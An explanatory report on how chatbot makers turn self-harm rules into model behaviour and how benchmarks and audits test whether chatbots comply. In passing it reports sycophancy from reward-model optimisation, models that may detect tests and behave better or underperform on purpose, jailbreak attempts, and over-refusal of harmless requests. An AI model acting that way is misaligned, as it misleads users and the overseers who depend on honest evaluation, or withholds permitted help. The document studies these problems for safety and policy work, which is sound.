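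Companies do not need a complete theory of right and wrong to sell a chatbot. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, suggests that a small set of widely accepted norms could be enough to rule out clearly unsafe behaviour in a commercial product. Researchers have largely settled on three such norms: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

A firm rule works well for the worst cases. Hart observed that a firm rule against killing is workable because, although the circumstances vary greatly, very few of them change how people judge the act. The same is true of a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide, so the psychiatrists' disputes about tone and disclaimers are no reason to delay a rule against that.

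Shared norms can also be enough when the exact answer matters little. Hart's example is which side of the road people drive on, where the important thing is that everyone knows the rule. The choice between putting a crisis notice above or below the chatbot's reply may be similar, and a regulator could make it without waiting for the experts to agree.

The minimal approach fails when norms conflict, which Millière acknowledges they do. On his account, a harmless chatbot should refuse requests that could create opportunities for harm, whether or not the user intends any, while a helpful one should answer questions. Both norms apply to the nurse's question and to the user who will not call the hotline, and adding a norm of honesty does not settle which one the chatbot should follow.

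Somebody therefore has to make the remaining choices. Hart described two ways legal systems handle this. A legislature can set a general aim and let a specialised body write detailed rules for each industry before anyone faces penalties. Or it can require people to take reasonable measures and leave the courts to fill in the details.

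## How do developers turn a written rule into a chatbot's behaviour?

The company that trains a chatbot's model usually makes these choices well before a specialised body or a court does. It writes down how the model should behave, trains the model towards that description, and adds instructions, filters and product features around it. A rule about self-harm goes through all these stages, and each can change what the rule means in practice.

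### The written rule

Developers call the written description a model spec. OpenAI's October 2025 version has a rule titled "Do not encourage self-harm, delusions, or mania". In it, OpenAI tells the assistant not to encourage or enable self-harm, to convey that the user is not alone, and always to advise a user in imminent danger to get help immediately.

The rule also covers hints that a user may be suicidal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. A reply that offers sympathy and then suggests hardware stores breaks the rule. An acceptable reply expresses concern and points the user to a mental health professional or a crisis line.

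The example is probably more useful to an engineer than the rule, because it shows how much the context should change the answer. But it doesn't cover a user who mentions the lost job on Monday and the rope on Thursday, or who wants the rope to tie down a trailer. OpenAI deliberately uses only a few examples, close to difficult boundaries, and relies on larger sets of tests to cover other cases.

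OpenAI also gives every rule an authority level. The self-harm rule has the highest level, "root", so neither operators nor users can switch it off. The longer guidance on mental health conversations, which includes not diagnosing users and not quitting the conversation, has a lower level, so operators can override it with explicit instructions. The operator of a homework app could plausibly tell the model to steer away from personal problems, as long as it still directed users in danger to help.

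Readers can't be sure that the current model has learned the rule. OpenAI usually aims for its spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind revisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it revised the spec again in August 2026. The changes included clarifying how the assistant should relate to teenagers and removing guidance for older models.

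### From a rule to examples

A model learns from many examples, so the developer has to turn a paragraph of rules into many judgments about particular replies. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions about 13,000 example answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 161,000 comparisons between answers in an Anthropic data set.

For sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe the warning signs and give wanted and unwanted replies. It uses these guides to train the model and to score it.

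The clinicians who write and rate replies for OpenAI add judgements that the public rule does not contain. Two clinicians disagreed about a reply about a quarter of the time. When that happens, the company can keep both verdicts, which gives the model conflicting signals, or pick one. Picking one teaches the model a policy that outsiders may never see, because OpenAI does not put every internal policy distinction into its public spec.

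### Three ways to train

The traditional method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People choose the reply they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot's model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

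Developers need the reward model because people cannot score the millions of replies that training uses. But its scores only approximate what people want. Ng and colleagues describe how replies commonly improve at first and then get worse, as training begins to favour replies that score well but that people don't prefer.

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed how this can undermine a written rule. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpecEval* that this behaviour contradicted OpenAI's own spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals. Sycophancy matters a great deal for the rule on self-harm and delusions, because a user with a delusion may be happiest with a chatbot that agrees.

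Anthropic's constitutional method, introduced in 2022, replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. The written principles therefore affect training directly, and the developer can produce far more judgments than people could. The drawback is that a model now interprets the principles.

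The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) argued that Anthropic had not explicitly specified what its models should do when values conflict, because it left the AI to decide how to balance competing principles. Anthropic has since published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which says the company wants its model to be like a person with good values who is also extremely good at their job. That still leaves much to the model's judgment, so the objection probably still applies in part.

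OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains a model to recall the relevant written policy and reason about it before answering. Such a model could consider whether the lost job and unpaid rent make the question about the rope an indirect sign of risk. OpenAI says the technique helps but is not a complete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that had only learned to offer a hotline whenever the word "suicide" appeared would do well on many training examples but still answer the rope question by recommending a hardware store.

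Even so, training can change behaviour quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 91% compliance in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. In difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. An automated system produced these scores. Clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o and counted 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. That is a large improvement, but roughly half of the undesired replies remained on these deliberately difficult tests.

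### Why nobody can read the rule in the model

A finished language model consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted a little at a time. It has no line of code for the rule, whereas a login gate does. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* said in 2024 that models "are not explicitly programmed".

A programmer can write the break reminder required by California's SB 243 in a few lines of ordinary code that record when the conversation started, compare that with the current time, and show a message after three hours. An inspector can read the code, or test it by setting the clock forward, and expect the same result the next day. The programmer still has to decide some details, such as whether a 20-minute pause restarts the three-hour count, but the inspector can see those decisions and a regulator can order a change.

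An inspector who opened the file containing a model's numbers would find no written rules to read. Interpretability research studies what the numbers do, but Ng and colleagues note that it does not yet provide guarantees for products in use. The inspector therefore has to send the chatbot messages and judge its replies, and even many good replies do not prove that the next one will be good.

A chatbot is also harder to repair than the timer, which a programmer can fix by changing one line. A developer who finds a bad reply about self-harm usually has to train the model on more examples, which can change its replies on other subjects. OpenAI says that training sometimes produces behaviour that contradicts the spec, and that it treats this as a serious bug.

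### The operator's instructions

The operator's standing instructions are ordinary text, so an inspector can read them if the operator hands them over. However, the instructions only influence the model's replies, and the model does not execute them as a computer executes code.

A small edit to a chatbot's instructions can have a large effect on its behaviour. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post by Chan for the research organisation GovAI, attributes a wave of antisemitic comments by Grok in July 2025 to a change in its instructions. Chan notes that a new version of xAI's risk framework, published the following month, described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes of this kind.

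Chan mentions one remedy, hardware-signed attestation, which is a technical proof that the instructions in use match the published ones. This would let outsiders catch a secret edit, but they would still have to test whether the model followed the instructions.

### Classifiers and their thresholds

Developers also use classifiers, models that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "at risk" and "not at risk". Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes one that scans conversations on the company's website, Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner directs the user to human support. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so a novelist who wants a scene about an overdose would probably see the banner too.

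A classifier typically gives each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system reacts. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 1,500 of them are at risk. That share, 0.15%, matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the classifier catches 95% of the at-risk users and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, it produces 1,425 correct alerts and 9,985 false ones, so only about one alert in eight is correct. It also misses 75 at-risk users.

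As with the suicidal messages discussed earlier, false alerts outnumber correct ones because real cases are so rare. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alerts to detect a useful share of the real cases.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The table adds two more thresholds, with error rates invented for illustration.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
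|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | About 1 in 35 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | About 1 in 8 |
| High (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 1,200 | 300 | 1,997 | About 3 in 8 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 225 more people and adds about 36 false alerts for each additional person found. Lowering it again, from middle to low, finds only 60 more people and adds about 670 false alerts for each.

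The right threshold depends on what an alert does. A banner that the user can ignore does little harm, so a company might accept a low threshold. A mistaken message to a teenager's parents can do a lot of harm, which is a reason to choose a higher one. A better classifier would produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer real cases, but someone would still have to choose its threshold.

None of the laws described so far sets this threshold. An operator could probably defend the threshold in any of the three rows as one of the "evidence-based methods" that SB 243 requires. The choice would also distort the reports that California will publish. If each alert triggered one crisis notice, an operator with the low threshold would report 51,410 notices and one with the high threshold would report 3,197, even if their users were identical. A reader could easily conclude that the second operator's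 chatbot had far fewer users in crisis.

### What happens after a flag

Once a classifier has flagged a conversation, ordinary code can take over, and this part is much easier to check. The contacts in Anthropic's banner come from ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support, so the model does not have to produce a phone number from memory. According to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, users may also see a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through thoughts of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model.

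Alerts to other people need more care. OpenAI first built them for parents, which works only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. It then extended them to adult users. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes how a user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

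A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, according to IT Brief UK, and the alert does not include any of the conversation. The reviewers should remove many of the false alerts, but their capacity limits how low OpenAI can set the threshold. At the middle threshold above, a service with 100 million weekly users who had all nominated a contact would send its reviewers about 1.1 million cases a week.

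Even reviewed alerts can mislead. OpenAI warns that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the user is experiencing, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*. The feature also cannot help anyone who has not nominated a contact, which probably includes many of the most isolated users.

### Do models follow their specs?

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used GPT-4.1 to write test messages and kept 20 per rule, or 2,360 in total. Language models then judged whether each reply complied.

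Their main measure sets a deliberately modest standard, that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules when that same model is the judge. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan notes that they may no longer apply to Google's models. The researchers picked messages that would produce both good and bad replies, so the scores do not measure how often the models break rules in everyday use.

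Some low scores came from a badly worded rule. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the assistant to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice, "without detailing what the advice should be used for". When models explained how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, the judges marked them down because they applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose. The same wording was still in OpenAI's October 2025 spec. If a developer used such a judge to reward replies during training, the model could learn to withhold CPR instructions.

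### Contradictions in the rules

A model can also fail because no reply would satisfy every rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for such cases. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters.

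The researchers gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 of these requests. The replies differed substantially across most of the models on more than 70,000 of them.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, all five models broke the spec on the same 1.1% of requests. That share rose to 5.1% in a sample of requests where the models had disagreed strongly with one another. If five models respond in very different ways and every reply breaks a rule, the spec itself is a likely cause.

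One contradiction involved requests for information that could be risky but also had legitimate research uses. OpenAI tells its models to assume users have good intentions, so refusing these requests broke that rule, but answering them broke the safety rules. A chatbot faces a similar conflict when the nurse asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous.

The spec also didn't distinguish between some responses that differed in important ways. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but the judges passed them all.

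The three language models that acted as judges often disagreed. One found fault with 48% of the replies and the other two with about 36%. Any two judges agreed 68–77% of the time, which is close to the figure for OpenAI's clinicians. Agreement among the three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the spec rather than carelessness.

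These requests were meant to be difficult, so contradictions would come up less often in ordinary use. Developers can also remove some contradictions by writing down which rule takes priority. OpenAI has done this for honesty and warmth by telling its models to be polite but not to tell white lies. But each such decision settles only one conflict, and Zhang and colleagues' method can generate hundreds of thousands.

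### Newer results

OpenAI now publishes its own test, with 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each prompt comes with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

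The improvement since GPT-4o looks real, although part of it comes from OpenAI grading an old model against new rules. The total score is weak evidence of how a model handles self-harm, because there are fewer than three prompts per clause, the prompts are everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and a failure of style counts as much as a dangerous answer. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

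Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models under more pressure, using four prompts for each rule that ranged from a direct request to an adversarial one. They looked separately at "hard" rules, which contain words such as "must". GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard rules on 58 of 160 prompts, or 36%. On Anthropic's hard rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed none of 88 prompts and a Claude Sonnet model failed 3 of 87.

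These figures overstate Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI's rules seem harder to follow. The two Claude models broke OpenAI's hard rules about 19% of the time. The version of GPT-4o tested is also old, released 16 months before that version of the spec. But on a smaller set of prompts, the newer GPT-5.5 still broke 32% of OpenAI's hard rules, compared with 42% for GPT-4o and 22–23% for the Claude models.

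Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They expect models to follow those rules most reliably, so their results may make the models look worse than they are. The omission also means the study reveals little about requests for suicide methods.

The choice of judge also had a large effect on the measured failure rates. On a sample of the replies, GPT-4o's failure rate on OpenAI's hard rules was 22.5% with one judge and 42.5% with another, though the ranking of the models barely changed. A buyer could therefore still use the results to choose the better of two chatbots, but a regulator who wanted to set a pass mark would also have to specify the judge.

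Chan would like developers to report regularly on how well their models follow each part of their specs, but he worries that companies under pressure to show high scores might make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. A developer could raise its score on the rope question by deleting the sentence about hints.

### Checks outside the model

Because training gives no guarantees, some researchers want more of the safety work to happen outside the model. Ng and colleagues make this case for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as running code or changing files. They compare training with a fixed rule requiring a person to approve certain commands. Training produces tendencies that can fail without anyone noticing, whereas people can see when someone has got around a fixed rule and can often repair the rule within hours.

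The paper supports its argument with 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026, and identifies for each one an outside check that could have prevented or limited the damage. These judgments were made in hindsight, but some are convincing. For example, Air Canada was held responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. A program that compared the chatbot's reply with the real policy could have caught the mistake.

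Parts of the self-harm rule suit this approach. Code can take the crisis number from a checked list and show the banner every time a classifier flags a conversation. This would solve a problem reviewers found in earlier chatbots, which often gave inaccurate information about emergency resources.

It is much harder to write a fixed rule for recognising the crisis, so Lyu and colleagues' system still relied on a language model to read the conversation. A check for self-harm that runs outside the chatbot also needs a classifier, which is itself a trained model with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues describe a filter against biological weapons, added to Claude 4 Opus, that blocked a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan.

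A second imperfect check can still help a great deal. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 5% of dangerous messages and a filter misses 10% of harmful replies. If the two fail independently, harmful replies reach the user for only 0.5% of dangerous messages. But if both miss the same subtle hints, perhaps because the developer trained them on similar examples, the figure could be as high as 5%. A company that wants to rely on both the model and the filter therefore has to test them together.

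Outside checks also share a weakness with training, in that someone must first decide what counts as a violation. Rhodes and Singer argue that nobody can enforce a rule they cannot specify and score. Most filters also only allow or block a reply. If a filter blocks a reply that tells a desperate user where to buy a rope, the user still needs an answer, which has to come from a fixed message or from the same model.

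## How can anyone test whether a chatbot meets a standard?

Nobody can tell whether a chatbot follows a rule by inspecting the numbers that make up its model, so testers have to send it messages and judge the replies. They must decide which harms to test for, which messages to send, which version of the product to run, how to judge the replies, and how many bad replies to allow. Changing any one of these decisions can turn a pass into a fail.

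AILuminate, one of the best-documented general tests, shows who makes these decisions in practice. It is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes academics and companies, developed it with help from the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark works.

### From a list of harms to a grade

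An MLCommons working group chose 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers, and MLCommons held no public comment period.

It then wrote down which replies count as violations. A reply may give information about suicide but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The group included disordered eating under self-harm, whereas the clinician who decided this for Lyu and colleagues' system left it out. Some of the group's other choices were lenient. Characters in a story may say things that the chatbot could not say directly, so the novelist's overdose scene would probably pass. For medical, legal and financial advice, the judges check only for a disclaimer, so a chatbot could be wrong about a medicine and still pass in that category if it suggested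 asking a doctor.

Three companies wrote the test messages, or prompts, under contract. The English test has 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divided at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practise on the first set, but MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that nobody can train a model specifically to pass them. The writers imagined two kinds of user, one who asks for something harmful outright and one who knows a little about safeguards. They used no messages from real users. Ghosh and colleagues say privacy would have made using such messages almost impossible. Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total.

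The tester also has to decide which version of a chatbot to test. MLCommons grades some models without any filters and others as complete systems, and lists the two groups separately. The choice matters because the same company's chatbot can answer differently through its website and its API, as Cantor and colleagues found. Companies can also keep their systems out of the published results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an official results page, lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose makers either prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

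Language models judge the replies, because people could not read 12,000 of them for every chatbot. To train these judges, MLCommons had three people label each reply in a sample and took the majority verdict. Several models judge each reply. MLCommons does not reveal which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, since a developer could otherwise install the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score without having a safe product. MLCommons designed the system to let as few harmful replies through as possible, so it wrongly fails many harmless ones.

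The last decision is the pass mark. AILuminate has five grades, and four of them depend on how other models perform.

| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference system's share |
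| Poor | 3 times the reference system's share or more |

The reference system combines the two best-scoring models among those that are small and openly available, and MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 2.8%, the chatbot is graded Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the chatbot is graded Fair, even though its replies haven't changed.

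A relative grade is useful to a company choosing between chatbots, because it shows what is currently achievable. It would work less well in a law, because an operator could not know in advance what result its chatbot needed, and a parent who read that a chatbot was "Good" would not learn how often it failed. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the judges' errors can make a result uncertain by more than one grade.

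MLCommons has published results in English and French. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, in which each test is still a single message and a single reply. Several leading models have earned ratings of Good or Very Good, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

AILuminate counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would be rated Excellent. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that addresses this problem by also testing chatbots with harmless requests on the same subjects. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched the index on 1 December. The final score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The index covers subjects on which nearly everyone agrees, including self-harm and child safety. It leaves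 out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as manipulation and bias, and Artificial Analysis has postponed sycophancy to a later version. A refusal counts as a success even if the chatbot doesn't ask whether the user is safe.

### How many clean replies are enough?

A chatbot with a perfect test score may still fail quite often in use, because serious failures can be too rare for a test to find.

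Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of risky conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful replies in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with that result. For large *n*, this rate is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no harmful replies in *n* conversations can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

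| Clean trials | Failure rate is below about | Failures this allows in a million risky conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

AILuminate's official set has 1,000 prompts on self-harm. If a chatbot answered all of them safely, its real failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.3%. If it failed once, it could still be rated Excellent in that category, and its real failure rate could be as high as almost 0.5%.

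These figures assume that every trial uses a fresh sample of the messages that users send. Many tests instead repeat a few questions many times, so they provide much less information than the same number of fresh samples would.

### Thirty questions about suicide

The research organisation RAND led a well-known study of this kind, published in 2025. Its researchers wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinical experts sorted them into five levels of risk. In 2024, the team asked each of three models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, every question 100 times, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*. The models gave 9,000 replies in total.

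The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined questions with very high risk, and that ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk. They did much worse on high-risk questions, one level below the top, which ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), one of the researchers said that ChatGPT had answered a high-risk question about poisons every time. Gemini's lower rate is not clearly better, because Gemini generally declined even low-risk questions.

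Each chatbot gave 3,000 replies, but the test did not amount to 3,000 independent trials. Asking the same question 100 times shows how much the replies to it vary, and reveals nothing about a question that nobody asked. Only six of the 30 questions were in the highest category. Even if those six were a random sample of such questions, a chatbot that declined all six could still answer up to 39% of the others. (The 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

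*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) later put the same 30 questions to three newer OpenAI models through the API, and showed how much can depend on a single question.

| Model | Direct answers, high risk (5 questions) | Direct answers, very high risk (6 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.1 gave 82 direct answers to the 600 messages with very high risk, and 81 of them were answers to the same question. If the researchers had left that question out, GPT-5.1 would have looked almost as careful as the other two.

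The table also shows why a test result can quickly go out of date. On another published set of prompts, the share of harmful replies about self-harm rose from 12% for GPT-5 to 44% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 29% for GPT-5.2. A safety certificate for GPT-5 would have been badly misleading about GPT-5.1. The tests were run without ChatGPT's instructions and filters, so people who used the website may have seen safer replies.

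Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, and their comparison included its mental health chatbot, Ash. Ash never directly answered the five high-risk questions, but it also directly answered only about 5% of the very-low-risk questions, which the OpenAI models answered every time. A therapist might have good reasons to respond indirectly to such a question. The measure does not distinguish a thoughtful indirect response from an unhelpful one, so a low rate of direct answers alone does not show that Ash is safer.

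### Longer conversations

People in distress rarely send a chatbot just one clear question. Risk often builds up over many messages, so checks on single replies can miss it, as Zhu and colleagues point out in their literature review.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, suggest how this could happen. A user expresses a suspicion and the chatbot takes it seriously. The user becomes more convinced and writes a more extreme message. Because a chatbot generates its replies from the whole conversation so far, its next reply may be more extreme too. To test this, they had one copy of GPT-4o mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, in ten-turn conversations about an incident at work. Over 300 simulations, each side's paranoia increased the other's.

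That is evidence that the feedback loop can occur, but not of how often it does. The researchers told the chatbot which manner to adopt, sometimes a paranoid one, and no real people took part. The model is also old now. But some real conversations last for days, which gives such a loop far more time to develop than a single-message test does.

Researchers now test longer conversations by having a program play the user. In SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues used a program to play teenagers, while VERA-MH simulates people at various levels of suicide risk. VERA-MH is more convincing than most tests because its developers checked the scoring against clinicians. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports that the clinicians' overall agreement with one another was 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. The automated judge agreed with their consensus in the vast majority of cases.

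Simulated users tend to be too agreeable, and real people can be hard to imitate. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had set up a code with Ash, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colours showed how serious they were. When the user later wrote in code, the separate safety classifier missed it, but the model interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. Nobody designing a benchmark would probably have thought to include such a case.

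The alternative is to check real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues took 20,000 at random from Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, and went through them as follows:

1. A language model read all the conversations and flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-injury.
2. The researchers set aside the 456 that Ash's safety classifier had already caught.
3. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80.
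4. The researchers checked whether Ash itself had offered crisis resources in those 80 conversations. It had done so in 77.

All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. That is a good result, but clinicians read only the conversations that the language model flagged, so the count excludes any failures it missed. The researchers also made flagging stricter for the December conversations, which may be one reason they found no failures in that half.

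Only the operator can easily run an audit like this, because no one else has the conversations. An outside inspector would need either access to very private messages or a way to trust the operator's count.

### Other reasons to doubt a pass

Automated judges can be too generous. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, asked three chatbots to rate possible replies to suicidal people, using a questionnaire designed for human counsellors. All three rated the replies as more appropriate than suicide experts did. According to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude did better on the questionnaire than trained mental health professionals, while Gemini did about as well as untrained school staff. Newer models may be better judges, and VERA-MH's results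 are encouraging. But testers have to recheck the judge for each kind of reply, because a model that can spot instructions for self-harm may still miss a subtly discouraging remark.

Human judges without clinical training also miss things. MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford for a more exact way to judge replies about self-harm. The psychiatrists sorted prompts by how strongly each suggested the user was suicidal, so that a judge could hold the chatbot to a different standard when the user was in despair than when the user was a student asking a question. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says that a future release will include this method.

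Many tests also borrow their questions from older ones. Artificial Analysis built its index from four public evaluations and one of its own, and Stamatis and colleagues reran four published sets. Borrowing makes results easier to compare, but it preserves old mistakes, and the questions may never have closely matched what users write. Two of the four sets that Stamatis and colleagues reran had become too easy to be much use, with every model scoring close to 100%.

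Researchers don't always explain what a test should measure. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways and labelled each paper by the behaviour it was trying to achieve. The most common label was "underspecified".

Several good scores may not add up to strong evidence either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. A company that reports eight good scores may therefore have shown only that its model refuses many requests.

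A company can also report only the benchmarks on which its model did well. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models. Nothing ensured that developers tested every major model on the same benchmarks.

Models can also learn the answers to a test. If a developer trains on a public set of prompts, even by accident, the score will rise more than safety does. Secret prompts help, but testing a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers means sending the prompts there, which could expose them to the developer. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a known risk, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can swap in.

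A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it responds more safely to an obvious test prompt than to an ordinary user, its score will be too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that statistical analysis of the answers can reveal simple forms of deliberate underperformance, but it may not catch subtler ones.

Users can deliberately try to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Stanford HAI reports that every model tested on AILuminate became less safe under such attempts.

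### What would a defensible pass mark need?

Imperfect tests can still be useful. A brake test on a dry track leaves out ice, worn tyres and tired drivers, but it keeps cars with bad brakes off the road. According to MLCommons, a good result on AILuminate means only that the test found no critical weakness. A bad result is more informative. Anyone who had run the 30 suicide questions on GPT-5.1 before its release would have found the one it answered 81% of the time, and could have fixed the problem.

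However, chatbot test results are harder to generalise than brake test results. A car that stops in time from 100 kilometres an hour will almost certainly stop in time from 90. GPT-5.1 gave one direct answer in 500 attempts at five of the most dangerous questions, but it answered the sixth in most attempts. A chatbot test therefore has to cover many more situations.

A test also has to allow for luck. Suppose a regulator wants harmful replies in fewer than 0.1% of risky conversations. The simplest rule is to require 3,000 trials without a failure, but a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 78% of the time. A larger test is fairer. With 30,000 trials and up to 20 failures allowed, the same chatbot would pass about 92% of the time, while one with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

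A test of that size needs automated judges, and their mistakes could easily decide the result. If they wrongly marked 1% of replies as harmful, they would produce about 300 false failures. Clinicians would have to read every flagged reply before it counted as a failure, which is feasible for a few hundred. They would also need to read a sample of the replies that passed to estimate how many harmful ones the judges had missed.

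The regulator would have to set several other details in advance. The 30,000 trials should be different conversations, some of them long, and they should resemble what people write to the product. The tester should use the finished app with its filters on. The regulator should also set a second limit on how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests or abandons a user who needs help, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to refuse everything.

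The pass should expire when the company changes the product. MLCommons already requires a company that advertises a grade to make clear that a new version is untested if the company changes the model, its standing instructions or its safety features. Retesting after every update would be expensive, but cheaper checks could help between full tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on several benchmarks from about ten well-chosen questions each, which cut the cost by 97–99%. Their method can also detect when a company has changed the model behind an API. Ten questions can show that an average score has changed but are far too few to find a rare failure.

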